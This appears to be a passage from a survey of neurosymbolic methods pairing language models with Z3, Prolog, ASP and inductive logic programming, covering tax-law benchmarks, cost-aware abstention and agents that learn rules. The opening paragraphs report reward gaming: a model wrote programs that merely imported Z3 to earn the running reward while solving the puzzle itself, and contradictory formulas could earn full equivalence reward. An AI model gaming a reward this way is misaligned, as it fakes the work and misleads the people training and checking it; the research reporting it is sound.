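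Some programs written by the model trained without the equivalence reward only imported Z3 and printed a message saying so. Such a program runs without error and uses the assigned solver, so it earned the 0.1 reward for running while the model answered the question by itself.

The equivalence reward needs a correct formula for every training problem and a list matching each variable to a statement in the story. SAT-Bench has both because it starts from the formulas. A contract or a lab policy comes with neither, so someone would have to write both by hand.

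The test is also weak for puzzles whose conditions cannot all hold. All contradictory formulas are equivalent, so a program containing only "*c* and not *c*" would earn the full equivalence reward on such a puzzle. The 94.0% may therefore include some formulas that misstate the story.

### Checking deductions without a true formula

The method in *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needs only the correct final answer. The model translates the clues into formal constraints, writes a series of deductions, each in English and in formal notation, and then gives its solution. During training, Z3 checks that the constraints lead to exactly one answer, then tests every deduction against them.

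A deduction earns a reward if it is novel, meaning that it follows from the clues but not from the earlier deductions. In the furniture puzzle, the poplar item costs more than Yvette's, so "Yvette's item is not poplar" would count. Repeating it later would earn nothing, and neither would "no two items have the same price", which is part of the puzzle's rules. Contradictions reduce the reward. A correct final answer adds the most to the reward and doubles the weight of the rewards for reasoning.

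Qwen3-8B solved 77.9% of the ZebraLogic grid puzzles after this training, compared with 70.9% when the reward depended only on the answer and a readable format. Without the novelty reward it solved 69.4%, so most of the gain seems to come from discouraging repetition.

Z3 checks the deductions against the model's own version of the clues. If the model misreads a clue and the puzzle still has one solution, deductions that follow from the misreading earn rewards, though the model loses the larger reward for the final answer. The trained model also solves new puzzles without a solver. Its deductions are in a form that Z3 could check, but someone would have to add that step.

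## Who writes the rules, and when to decline an answer

In most of the systems described so far, the language model writes both the facts and the rules, such as the rule that keeps suspended staff out of the lab. The lab could instead have a programmer write `may_enter` once and use the model only to turn staff records into facts. Or the model could answer "No, Ben may not enter" by itself, and a solver could check the answer afterwards.

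| Division of labour | What the model writes | What the solver does | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written program | Rules and facts | Derives the answer | Checking the rules |
| Expert-written rules | Facts only | Derives the answer | Writing the rules and keeping them up to date |
| Solver as a check | An answer, and a program to test it | Confirms or contradicts the answer | Handling cases where the two differ |

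Expert-written rules are worth the effort when many questions depend on them. In a 2023 system by Yang and colleagues, one hand-written module about events over time was used for 13 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of questions about very short stories. GPT-3 extracted the facts, and the system scored 99.99%, compared with 86.18% for GPT-3 reasoning step by step.

Extraction also costs money before the first answer. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a catalogue of ways to combine models with rules, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) report a test on 376 documents from 100 agreements. Extracting the facts cost a one-time 43.6 cents, while a model working alone cost 1.2 cents per question, so extraction pays for itself after 37 questions if later queries to the rules cost nothing. Extraction also made the answers more complete. The model alone got none of six exhaustive lists exactly right, while rules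 working from the extracted facts answered all ten test questions correctly.

### A case from SARA

The most detailed comparison of the three divisions uses tax law. *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020) introduced SARA, which contains nine simplified sections of the US tax code and 376 invented cases. Of these cases, 276 ask a yes-or-no question and 100 ask how much tax someone owes. The researchers translated the sections and cases into Prolog by hand, and their program answers every case correctly.

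Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, print a shortened version of one case. Alice and Bob married on 3 February 2017 and filed separate tax returns for that year. Alice earned $39,212 and Bob had no income. How much tax does Alice owe for 2017? In SARA's notation, the facts look like this:

```
marriage_(m).
agent_(m, alice).
agent_(m, bob).
start_(m, "2017-02-03").
income_(i).
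agent_(i, alice).
amount_(i, 39212).
start_(i, "2017-12-31").
```

The marriage and the income are events with names of their own, `m` and `i`, and the other facts attach people, dates and amounts to them. The query is `tax(alice, 2017, Amount)`. The rules then lead to the answer in four steps:

1. Alice gets the standard deduction for a married person who files separately, $3,000.
2. She gets an exemption of $2,000 for herself and another $2,000 for Bob.
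3. Her taxable income is $39,212 − $7,000 = $32,212.
4. The tax is $2,767.50 plus 28% of the income above $18,450, which comes to $6,620.86, or $6,621.

The exemption for Bob has conditions much like those of the lab rule. In simplified Prolog:

```
spouse_exemption(P, S, Year) :-
    married(P, S, Year),
    \+ joint_return(P, S, Year),
    \+ has_income(S, Year),
    \+ dependent_of_another(S, Year).
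```

In 2023, GPT-4 misread this provision when given a case in which the couple filed jointly. It granted the exemption and cited the joint return as one of its reasons (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023, *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?*). In the same study, GPT-4's answer was off by at least 10% in 22 numerical cases, and every error came from misreading the statutes rather than from arithmetic. Expert-written rules prevent this kind of error because the model no longer has to interpret the statutes.

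### The price of a wrong answer

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tested all three divisions on the 100 numerical cases. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the true tax to the dollar. They also estimated what each outcome would cost in practice:

```
y = the tax owed          p = the system's answer

the system declines                  cost = $270
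p is more than y                     cost = p - y
y - p is more than $5,000
    and more than 10% of y           cost = 20% of (y - p)
anything else                        cost = $0
```

The cost of handing a case to a person is set at $270, the average amount Americans spend on filing their taxes. The 20% is the US penalty for a substantial underpayment. The average cost over all cases is what a company would have to charge per return to cover its errors.

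Suppose someone owes $30,000. These are the costs of four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|
| The system answers $31,200 | $1,200 |
| The system answers $26,000 | $0 |
| The system answers $20,000 | $2,000 |
| The system declines | $270 |

Declining is worthwhile when the probability of an error times its cost exceeds $270. If a wrong answer would cost $2,000, the system should decline when the probability of an error is above 13.5%.

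The formula has two weaknesses. It assigns no cost to the answer of $26,000, although that answer is wrong and the taxpayer still owes $4,000. A few very large cases can also dominate the average. The largest tax in the original dataset is $2,242,833, so answering $0 in that one case would add almost $4,500 to the average cost over 100 cases. The counts of right and wrong answers are therefore as important as the average cost.

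### When the model writes the whole program

In the direct method, the model read the nine sections in plain English, along with the case, and calculated the tax itself. In the Prolog method, it read the same text but wrote a program with the rules and facts that the case needed. SWI-Prolog ran the program for up to ten seconds. If the program failed, ran out of time or returned something other than an amount, the system declined the case, so the model did not have to judge when to decline.

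The results columns give the number of correct, wrong and declined cases out of 100. The direct method never declined.

| Model | Direct | Cost per case | Prolog | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 / 78 / 0 | $739 | 11 / 43 / 46 | $2,099 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 / 0 | $304 | 38 / 10 / 52 | $250 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 / 0 | $533 | 39 / 31 / 30 | $229 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 / 0 | $6,432 | 75 / 15 / 10 | $47 |
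| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0 | $299 | 53 / 13 / 34 | $123 |

A system that declined every case would cost $270 per case. All five models cost more than that when they answered directly, and four of the five cost less when they worked through Prolog. But of the nine models in the study, only o3 gave more correct answers through Prolog. The others gave fewer, and the smallest models rarely wrote a program that ran.

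GPT-5 gave 24 wrong answers when it worked directly and 13 when it used Prolog, but most of that drop came from answering fewer questions. If it had worked directly and declined 34 cases at random, it would have given about 50 correct answers and 16 wrong ones. With Prolog it gave 53 correct answers and 13 wrong ones. Failed execution is a weak warning sign of a wrong answer, since a program with a misread tax rule usually still runs.

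Handschuh and colleagues recommend recording a failed call, a badly formatted reply, an unclear judgement and a logical "unknown" as four separate results. The tax formula assigns a cost of $270 to every refusal, but a person taking over the case would want to know which of these happened. A badly formatted reply needs only another attempt, while an "unknown" may mean the taxpayer left something out.

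### When experts have written the rules

Jurayj and colleagues then gave SWI-Prolog the expert-written rules, so the model only had to write the facts, using the rules' vocabulary. For each case, o4-mini ranked the other 99 by similarity of logical structure, and the prompt included the top five with their Prolog translations.

The study pairs ordinary chat models with reasoning models built on the same base, though GPT-4.1 and o3 only probably share one. Each entry again gives correct, wrong and declined cases.

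| Chat model | Result | Reasoning model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 42 / 38 / 20 | R1 version of Qwen2.5 | 47 / 33 / 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 / 27 / 3 | R1 version of Llama 3.3 | 29 / 57 / 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78 / 18 / 4 | DeepSeek-R1 | 40 / 16 / 44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87 / 8 / 5 | o3 | 81 / 13 / 6 |

Three of the four chat models beat their reasoning counterparts. DeepSeek-V3 went from 11 correct answers to 78, which shows that much of the difficulty lay in formalizing the statutes. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that long reasoning helps a model find the relevant sections and do the arithmetic, but distracts it from the simpler task of imitating five examples. DeepSeek-R1's 44 refusals fit this explanation, since a model that departs from the examples tends to write facts that the rules cannot use.

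The explanation doesn't hold for reasoning models in general. The Qwen pair shows the opposite pattern, and the six-case gap between GPT-4.1 and o3 could be chance. GPT-5, which can also reason at length, got 86 cases right. Both large gaps involve reasoning models from DeepSeek's R1 project, but the Qwen pair also includes one, so DeepSeek's training method alone doesn't explain the gaps.

Newer results also show no general disadvantage for reasoning models. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, repeated the comparison with later models. Their prompt explained SARA's conventions, for example that the "agent" of a `son_` fact is the child and not the parent. These are the percentages of correct answers:

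| Model | Amounts, direct | Amounts, expert rules | Yes-or-no, direct | Yes-or-no, expert rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 82.3% | 83.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.7% | 81.3% | 85.7% | 83.5% |
| o4-mini | 59.4% | 85.4% | 93.8% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.9% | 87.5% | 89.7% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.3% | 87.5% | 94.9% | 86.8% |

Here the reasoning models are slightly ahead at extracting facts. For calculating amounts, expert rules helped every model in the table, but the benefit shrank from 72 points for GPT-4o to 6 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newest of these models date from late 2025, so today's models may need the rules less. Some of the direct scores may also be too high, because SARA has been public since 2020 and several models could tell its exact wording from close paraphrases.

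On yes-or-no questions, the models did better without Prolog. The gap comes from questions that involve no calculation, such as whether someone counts as a dependent. On these, Gemini 3 Pro scored 92% answering directly and 80% using the expert rules. Kordjamshidi and colleagues attribute this to the simpler reasoning these questions require. Negation as failure may also contribute, since Prolog answers "no" whenever the model omits a fact needed for a "yes".

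### Rules that go out of date

Expert-written rules can give wrong answers when they omit current law. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, the presenter had it calculate a couple's tax for 2018, and it answered $10,597.68. The case and the statutes came from SARA, which gives the answer as $10,598. But SARA leaves out the section with the lower rates that apply from 2018. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues restored that section, GPT-4 gave the correct answer, $6,216.72. A solver running SARA's rules would still return $10,598.

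Keeping a full set of rules current is expensive. The US government's free filing service, Direct File, took more than two years and $16 million to build, though that covered the whole service and not just its rules. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models write the rules instead. The resulting code covers 26 tax forms in more than 10,000 lines of Lean, used here as an ordinary programming language, with a separate function for each box on a form. The system ran the functions on example returns that people had prepared, compared the value in every box, and had the model rewrite the functions that were wrong.

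For tax year 2025, GPT-6 got 38% of test returns completely right working directly, and 66% with web search. The rules it wrote got 95% right after one pass and 100% after repair. The percentages suggest that the direct method was tested on 50 returns and the rules on 40, so the comparison is not exact, but the gap is large. Claude Opus 5.5's rules went from 52.5% to 85% after the box-by-box repair, and to 95% with ordinary debugging. The test does not cover extracting facts from text, because the taxpayers' figures were supplied as inputs.

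People still had to supply the example returns, at most two per form. These returns covered 93% of the boxes but only 44% of the branches in the code, so a faulty exception could easily go undetected.

An error in a shared rule also affects many cases. GPT-5.5's program for tax year 2024 filled in 91.4% of the boxes correctly but got only 35.3% of the returns right, mainly because it had the refund line wrong and so failed on every return with a refund. A model that works through each case separately would not necessarily repeat its mistake.

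The reference rules have faults too. Han and colleagues compared 50 of Claude's functions with the reference version, using formal proofs and counterexamples. They proved 43 equivalent. Six of the other seven differed because of Claude's errors, and the seventh because of an error in the reference, which gave some widowed taxpayers $400,000 where the instructions specify $200,000.

### Declining when two attempts disagree

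A system can run a case twice and accept the result only if both attempts give the same amount. This is abstention by disagreement. Jurayj and colleagues tried it with each method:

| Model and method | One attempt | Two matching attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct | 76 / 24 / 0 | 73 / 9 / 18 |
| GPT-5, its own Prolog rules | 53 / 13 / 34 | 31 / 5 / 64 |
| GPT-5, expert rules | 86 / 9 / 5 | 84 / 6 / 10 |
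| GPT-4.1, expert rules | 87 / 8 / 5 | 81 / 5 / 14 |

Disagreement was a better signal for declining an answer than failed execution. When GPT-5 worked directly, requiring a match removed 15 wrong answers and 3 correct ones. When it wrote its own Prolog rules, a match was much harder to get because both programs had to run, and the system answered only 36 cases.

Whether the lost coverage is worth it depends on how expensive the remaining errors are. For GPT-4.1 with expert rules, a second attempt lowered the cost per case from $248 to $40. Its eight wrong answers had cost about $23,400 in total, and the five that remained cost $228. For GPT-5 with expert rules, the second attempt raised the cost from $15.78 to $29.28. Its nine wrong answers had cost only $228 to begin with, so the extra refusals brought no saving. (Jurayj and colleagues attribute the $15.78 in their text to two matching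 attempts, but their results table gives it for one.)

The two attempts can also use different methods, so that the solver checks the model's own answer. GPT-4.1 calculated the tax directly, and the system accepted the answer only if the expert rules gave the same amount. The system got 47 cases right and none wrong, but declined 53. GPT-4.1 could solve only 48 cases directly, so the check could not approve many more. The system had got 87 cases right when it used the expert rules' result directly, so where good rules exist, using them only as a check gives up many correct answers.

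The check is more useful when no one has written a complete set of rules, but it is also less reliable then. *From Argumentation to Labeled Logic Program for LLM Verification* (Galitsky, 2026) uses a model to turn an answer and background knowledge into a logic program, and flags the answer as false if the program defeats it with a probability above 0.9. The detection score, which combines how many false answers the system finds with how many of its flags are right, reached 0.85 on questions about common misconceptions. That score is based on little evidence, since only 2% of the 1,000 test answers were false. On synthetic patient accounts of illness, the score stayed between 0.32 and 0.39, which Galitsky attributes to vague language and symptoms left implicit.

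### Cases with missing or contradictory facts

The case description may be incomplete or contradictory. Sadowski and Chudziak altered SARA cases and had six models calculate the tax directly, with the option of declining. GPT-5 mini declined when they removed Alice's income, but it still gave its original answer of $6,621 when they added a sentence saying that she and Bob filed jointly and left in the one about separate returns.

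The four most accurate models declined at most 15% of such contradictory cases and gave the original answer in 63% to 76% of them. Checking whether three attempts disagreed caught only 11% to 35% of the contradictions, though most of the models ran with random sampling turned off, which makes their attempts more alike. When asked in a separate call only to check whether the facts were complete and consistent, the same models found 75% to 83% of the contradictions. Declining whenever this check found a contradiction lowered accuracy on sound cases by at most 5.1 points.

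Rules written by experts might not expose the contradiction either. Kordjamshidi and colleagues give their models a predicate for joint returns but none for separate ones, because the rules can infer a separate return from the absence of a joint one. A model that translated both sentences would write a `joint_return_` fact for one and nothing for the other. Prolog would then calculate the tax for a joint return, and nothing in the program would show the conflict. The check therefore has to examine the text before the model translates it.

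## Learning rules from examples and from experience

Sometimes nobody has written the rules down. The lab, for example, might have only a log of successful and refused attempts to enter. Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a form of machine learning that finds rules to account for such a log. It produces a logic program, which people can read and a solver can run.

An ILP task starts from background knowledge B, usually a set of facts, along with positive examples E+ and negative examples E-. The aim is to find a set of rules H, called a hypothesis, that meets two conditions:

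```
completeness:  every statement in E+ follows from B and H
consistency:   no statement in E- follows from B and H
```

### A rule for grandparents

Suppose the background knowledge is that Ann is Bob's parent, and Bob is the parent of Cal and Dee:

```
parent(ann,bob).  parent(bob,cal).  parent(bob,dee).
```

The positive examples are `grandparent(ann,cal)` and `grandparent(ann,dee)`. The negative examples are `grandparent(ann,bob)` and `grandparent(bob,cal)`. A search might try three candidates:

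1. `grandparent(X,Y) :- parent(X,Z).` This makes anyone with a child the grandparent of everybody. It covers both positive examples but also both negative ones, so it is too general. Any rule that is more general still will fail too, and the search can skip them all.
2. `grandparent(X,Y) :- parent(X,Z), parent(Z,Y), parent(Y,W).` This requires the grandchild to have a child. It covers neither positive example, so it is too specific, and adding more conditions cannot help.
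3. `grandparent(X,Y) :- parent(X,Z), parent(Z,Y).` This covers both positive examples, through Bob, and neither negative one.

In Popper, an established ILP system, an ASP solver generates a candidate, Prolog tests it, and each failure adds constraints that exclude a family of rules from the search.

The four examples also fit a wrong rule, `grandparent(ann,Y) :- parent(bob,Y).`, which is useless for any other family. ILP systems reduce the risk of learning such rules with a language bias, a specification of what rules may look like. A bias that allows only variables as arguments would exclude this rule, and so would examples from a second family.

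Sometimes the available predicates make the rules clumsy. With only `mother` and `father`, the definition of a grandparent takes four rules, one for each combination. Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, show how an extra predicate shortens it:

```
grandparent(X,Y) :- new1(X,Z), new1(Z,Y).
new1(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).
new1(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
```

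Some ILP systems can invent such a predicate but cannot give it a meaningful name. Here `new1` means "parent". Gentili and colleagues use language models to suggest meaningful names for invented predicates.

### Letting a language model propose the rules

Popper's search space grows very quickly as the background knowledge becomes more complex. Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026), in *ALBI*, replace the ASP solver that generates candidates with a language model and keep Prolog as the tester. The loop runs for up to 20 rounds:

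1. The model reads the background knowledge, the examples and a list of permitted predicates. It proposes three candidates: a simple one, a more specific one and one with a different structure.
2. SWI-Prolog tests each candidate on every example.
3. If a candidate covers all the positive examples and no negative ones, the search ends. The model then tries to simplify the rules, and Prolog checks each simpler version.
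4. If a candidate covers only some of the positive examples but no negative ones, the system keeps its good rules and starts a new round for the remaining examples.
5. Otherwise the model receives the best candidate, a label such as "too general" or "too specific", and some of the examples it got wrong.

The loop is similar to repairing a program from solver messages, but the examples also reveal programs that run and give wrong answers. Unlike Popper, ALBI is not guaranteed to find a rule whenever one exists, because the model does not search exhaustively.

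Benterki and colleagues tested ALBI on 30 tasks from Popper's collection, including short list-processing programs, the rules of games, and Zendo, a game about guessing a hidden rule. The tasks were small, with solutions averaging fewer than three rules. The researchers also ran every task with the predicates renamed `p1`, `p2` and so on, to test whether the models relied on the meaning of names such as `parent`.

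| System | Tasks solved | Rounds, original names | Rounds, meaningless names | Seconds per task, original names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | 30 of 30 | 6.8 | not tested | 82 |
| ALBI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 of 30 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 334 |
| ALBI with GPT 5.4 Pro | 30 of 30 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1,632 |
| ALBI with Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 of 30 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 398 |

With meaningless names, the models still solved every task but needed 1.36 to 1.67 times as many rounds. The extra rounds came mostly from a few hard tasks. On one Zendo task, ALBI needed 4 rounds and two rules with the original names, but 11 rounds and seven rules with meaningless ones. Popper was not included in this test because names do not affect its search.

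The result shows that the models can find rules without clues from predicate names. It is weaker evidence that they work out the rules from scratch, because the tasks come from a public collection and renaming the predicates leaves the pattern of facts and examples intact. A model may still recognise a familiar exercise, such as checking whether a list contains an item. Popper solved all 30 tasks too, so the test doesn't show whether ALBI can handle problems that a conventional search can't solve.

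"Solved" also means only that the rules fit the given examples. One task is Andersen's analysis, a method for working out which memory locations each variable in a program may point to. It has no negative examples, so even a rule that everything points to everything would meet both ILP conditions. Three different results therefore count as successes. Gemini wrote the four textbook rules. Popper's solution relied on a coincidence in the facts and would fail on larger programs. GPT 5.4 Pro simplified a correct rule into a wrong one that still fitted the examples.

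### A whole program from questions and answers

Other systems learn from questions with known answers. *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* describes a method that starts with a working program and has a model change it only when the program fails on an example. The agents that Higuera Ruiz and colleagues tested have a harder task because they start from an empty file, with an hour to work and access to clingo.

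Their tests use three benchmarks. CLEVR has computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, GQA has real photographs, and CLEVRER has short videos of colliding objects, with questions about causes and about what would have happened otherwise. The facts come from the datasets' own annotations. For "Is the frisbee yellow?", the input includes these facts:

```
has_attr(2718, class, frisbee).
has_attr(2718, color, yellow).
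select(1, 0, frisbee).
verify_attr(2, 1, color, yellow).
```

The first two describe the object, and the last two break the question into the steps of selecting the frisbee and then checking that its colour is yellow. The agent has to write rules that carry out every type of step in the dataset.

Each run gave the agent 100 training examples and scored its program on 200 questions that it had not seen. Nine models took part, with three runs per setting. The table shows average accuracy for the six that did best, next to the handwritten programs:

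| Author of the rules | CLEVR | GQA | CLEVRER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 97.5% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 41.8% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 85.0% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.2% | 85.0% | 39.8% |
| People | 100% | 77.5% | no program available |

The other three models scored between 0% and 18%. Two of them, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, mostly failed before writing any rules. The smaller one often sent tool calls in the wrong format, and the larger one's sessions all ended after one or two calls.

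Working with the solver made a large difference. When the models had to write the program in one attempt, with ten examples and no tools, Opus scored 46.7% on GQA, and none of Sonnet's programs ran. GPT-5 was the exception, scoring 50.2% on GQA in one attempt and 41.8% as an agent, although its agent runs varied so much that the gap may be chance. The agents' gains required many more tokens. On GQA, Sonnet's agent read nearly 12 million tokens per run, mostly its own history, compared with about 56,000 for the single attempt.

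Some of what the agents learned is specific to the dataset. One of Sonnet's GQA programs lists which labels count as furniture or as a device, and has a comment saying that the class labels are inconsistent. It also gives an object named "horse" the second name "horses". An open-ended question is scored as correct if the right answer is among those the program derives, so giving both forms can only help. These rules may explain part of the lead over the handwritten program, and they would be little use with other photographs and labels.

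### Learning from failed actions

An agent can collect its own examples by acting. An action that works is a positive example, and one that fails is a negative example. The agent can learn rules from these examples about what each action requires and what effects it has, then use the rules to plan or to veto a bad action.

*AGEL-Comp* is a system for a role-playing computer game. Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *AGEL-Comp*, illustrate its loop with a coin that lies next to a fire:

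1. A language model plans to walk up to the fire and take the coin. The agent's rules don't mention fire, so the plan passes the check.
2. The agent loses 50 health points, which its rules did not predict.
3. The system searches its memory for an occasion when the same action went as expected. If the failed situation contains exactly one fact that the successful one lacked, the system treats that fact as the cause. Here it is the fire.
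4. An ILP component generalises from this and adds rules to the program:

```
causes_damage(X) :- is_harmful(X).
is_harmful(fire).
```

5. The next time the model plans to approach a fire, a checker derives the damage and rejects the plan, and the model has to propose another.

The checker is a neural theorem prover, which matches predicates by similarity instead of requiring identical names. It returns a score, so its results lack the guarantee that Prolog or clingo would give, although Shahid and Rothe describe it as providing a guarantee.

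They tested four versions of the agent on ten quests, with four language models and three runs each. These are the averages over the models, the strongest of which were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Version | Quests completed | Completed at the first try |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 75.0% | 3.3% |
| Checker but no learning | 76.7% | 8.3% |
| Learning but no checker | 91.7% | 22.5% |
| Learning and checker | 100% | 60.0% |

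The checker barely helped without learning because the agent's rules were incomplete, so it kept approving plans that were valid under those rules but failed in the game. Learning without the checker helped more, but the agent still carried out plans that a check against its rules could have rejected. The researchers built the game and its quests to test this kind of learning, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

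Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *NeSyC*, use ASP both to judge rules and to plan. A language model proposes rules about what actions require, and an ASP solver scores each set of rules:

```
score = share of positive examples covered - share of negative examples covered
```

Examples from the current surroundings count for more. The ASP solver then uses the best rules to plan, and any failed action sends the system back to revise them. Choi and colleagues compared NeSyC with CLMASP, which also plans with ASP but uses rules fixed in advance. ALFWorld and VirtualHome are simulated households, and the figures are the share of tasks completed:

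| What changes during a task | NeSyC, ALFWorld | CLMASP, ALFWorld | NeSyC, VirtualHome | CLMASP, VirtualHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.9% | 88.5% | 82.3% | 76.4% |
| The state of objects | 78.9% | 58.8% | 79.6% | 28.9% |
| Objects, goals and what actions require | 70.7% | 23.8% | 77.5% | 0.0% |

Fixed rules did slightly better in ALFWorld when nothing changed, but they were much worse in a changing world.

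Another approach learns rules only where the language model's predictions are wrong. *WALL-E* (2024) introduced it, and *WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended it. The model predicts whether each action will succeed, and the system compares the predictions with what happened. The system derives rules from these comparisons, such as "making something fails if no table is nearby", and converts them into Python functions. It keeps a small set of rules that corrects as many of the wrong predictions as possible. WALL-E 2.0 completed 98% of ALFWorld tasks after four rounds of learning.

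### Vetoing an action before it runs

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *OntoAct*, learn rules from existing records before the agent acts. In their main test, a simulated factory has a hidden fault, and the agent inherits old maintenance logs. The system works as follows:

1. A language model reads the logs and proposes facts and general rules, each with a reference to the records behind it.
2. Ordinary code admits a proposal only if it uses a fixed vocabulary, cites real records and passes tests, for example that the records don't contradict it.
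3. During the task, the model proposes a possible cause and an action.
4. A checker compares both with the admitted rules and the current readings. It counts each condition as true, false or unknown. It blocks an action that violates a condition, but a missing reading alone does not block an action.
5. If the checker blocks the action, the model receives the reason and can try again. The outcome of each repair then confirms or refutes the suspected cause.

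The strongest competitor was IfR, which writes its rules in plain English and has no checker. Both ran on GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Size of factory | Faults repaired, OntoAct | Faults repaired, IfR | Failed repairs per task, OntoAct | Failed repairs per task, IfR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 78.6% | 64.3% | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| Medium | 83.3% | 66.7% | 2.4 | 11.9 |
| Large | 90.0% | 65.0% | 1.6 | 17.8 |

Lee and colleagues also measured the effect of the veto itself. They used Mars, a Minecraft-like survival game whose rules differ from what a model would expect, and looked at requirements that both systems had learned correctly, such as the materials for making an object. OntoAct's first proposals violated these requirements in 70 of 245 cases. The checker stopped all 70, and 54 of the replacement actions succeeded. IfR violated them in 20 of 107 cases and detected each violation only when the attempt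 failed.

The veto can enforce only the rules the system has learned. In the same game, OntoAct issued 159 commands for actions whose material requirements it had learned, and it had the materials for all of them. It issued another 622 commands for actions without such a rule, and it lacked the materials for 363 of them.

Better models also narrowed the gap between OntoAct and IfR. With Luna, OntoAct averaged a score of 15.9 in the altered Mars worlds, against 9.6 for IfR. When Luna reasoned at length before acting, OntoAct scored 23.0 and IfR 20.6.

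### How learned rules go wrong

The simplest failure is a rule that fits a few examples by accident, like the one that mentions Ann and Bob by name. This can happen in AGEL-Comp because it can create a rule from a single pair of episodes. It also looks only for facts that were present when the action failed and absent when it succeeded. Suppose the agent once walked through fire safely because it wore protective boots. If it later burns itself without them, the failed situation contains nothing that the safe one lacked, so the agent learns nothing.

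Mistakes in the examples are a second source of wrong rules. In NeSyC, a language model translates what the agent observes into facts, and the solver has no means of questioning them. ILP's two conditions make no allowance for such errors, and Benterki and colleagues tested ALBI only on clean data. ALBI's scoring formula shows how much one mistake could matter:

```
no negative examples covered:   score = 100 + percentage of positive examples covered
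some negative examples covered: score = F1 / (1 + number of negative examples covered)
```

F1 is a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1. Suppose someone mistakenly records `grandparent(ann,dee)` as a negative example. The correct rule now covers one positive and one negative example, so its score is about 0.33. A rule that covers nothing scores 100. ALBI would treat the correct rule as too general and prompt the model to narrow it.

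A third failure is a rule that forbids too much because it lacks a condition or an exception. Lee and colleagues rebuilt NeSyC for their comparison, and in the altered Mars worlds it did nothing in 5,325 of 6,326 turns. One cause was a learned rule that required the agent to have a certain tool, whatever it was doing. In simplified ASP, with a pickaxe as the tool, the first line below is the kind of rule it learned and the second is what it needed:

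```
:- not has(pickaxe).
:- do(mine_iron), not has(pickaxe).
```

The first line rules out every situation in which the agent has no pickaxe, including the start of the game, so the planner finds no plan. The system then waits. It revises its rules only after the game rejects a command, and waiting is never rejected, so the faulty rule remains. These results come from a competing team's reconstruction of NeSyC, and the original did well in its own tests. On the factory tasks, the reconstruction also lacked negative examples because the maintenance logs contained no failed actions.

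Any agent that learns mainly from failure can correct a rule that is too loose when it tries something that doesn't work, but a rule that is too strict keeps it from making the attempt that would prove the rule wrong. OntoAct's admission tests reduce this risk by comparing each proposed rule with recorded successes, but they can't catch an overly strict rule if no recorded success contradicts it.

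Learned rules, like expert-written ones, can also go out of date. In a changing world, NeSyC did much better than fixed rules because it revised its rules and gave recent examples more weight. OntoAct's tests keep the workings of each world fixed during a task, and Lee and colleagues leave revising learned rules to future work. Shahid and Rothe list detecting outdated rules among the problems to solve before real-world use. A lapsed restriction is especially hard to notice because obeying it causes no error. An agent can check by occasionally trying a forbidden action, which does little harm in a game but could damage a real factory.

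## When a solver beats the model working alone

The furniture puzzle has only 36 arrangements, so a language model can work through them in its own text. A grid puzzle with twelve houses and twelve categories has (12!)¹² arrangements, or about 10¹⁰⁴, so a solver's search should help a great deal. Other problems are hard because every step has to follow long or unusual rules exactly. Still others are hard because the text may be vague or rely on background knowledge, and a solver can't help with reading. How much a solver adds depends on what makes the problem hard and on how well the model writes programs.

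### Grid puzzles and board games

Ishay and Lee gave their five models the same problems with and without clingo. With clingo, the models had the short guide to ASP and could revise their programs. BoardgameQA problems contain conflicting rules about a game and specify which rule takes priority.

| Model | Larger grid puzzles, alone | With ASP | BoardgameQA, alone | With ASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
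| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.3% | 97.7% | 89.8% | 96.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.0% | 70.3% | 93.0% | 94.7% |
| o4-mini | 34.0% | 76.7% | 88.2% | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 27.7% | 75.0% | 81.0% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7.0% | 37.0% | 71.3% | 44.0% |
| Average | 24.2% | 71.3% | 84.7% | 82.4% |

On the 12×12 puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none alone and all of them with ASP, using about 25,000 tokens per puzzle either way. Without a solver, the reasoning models' output grew with puzzle size up to 8×8, then shrank as their accuracy collapsed, whereas with ASP it kept growing. A model that writes a program needs roughly one constraint per clue, and the solver, clingo, searches the possible arrangements, whose number grows far faster.

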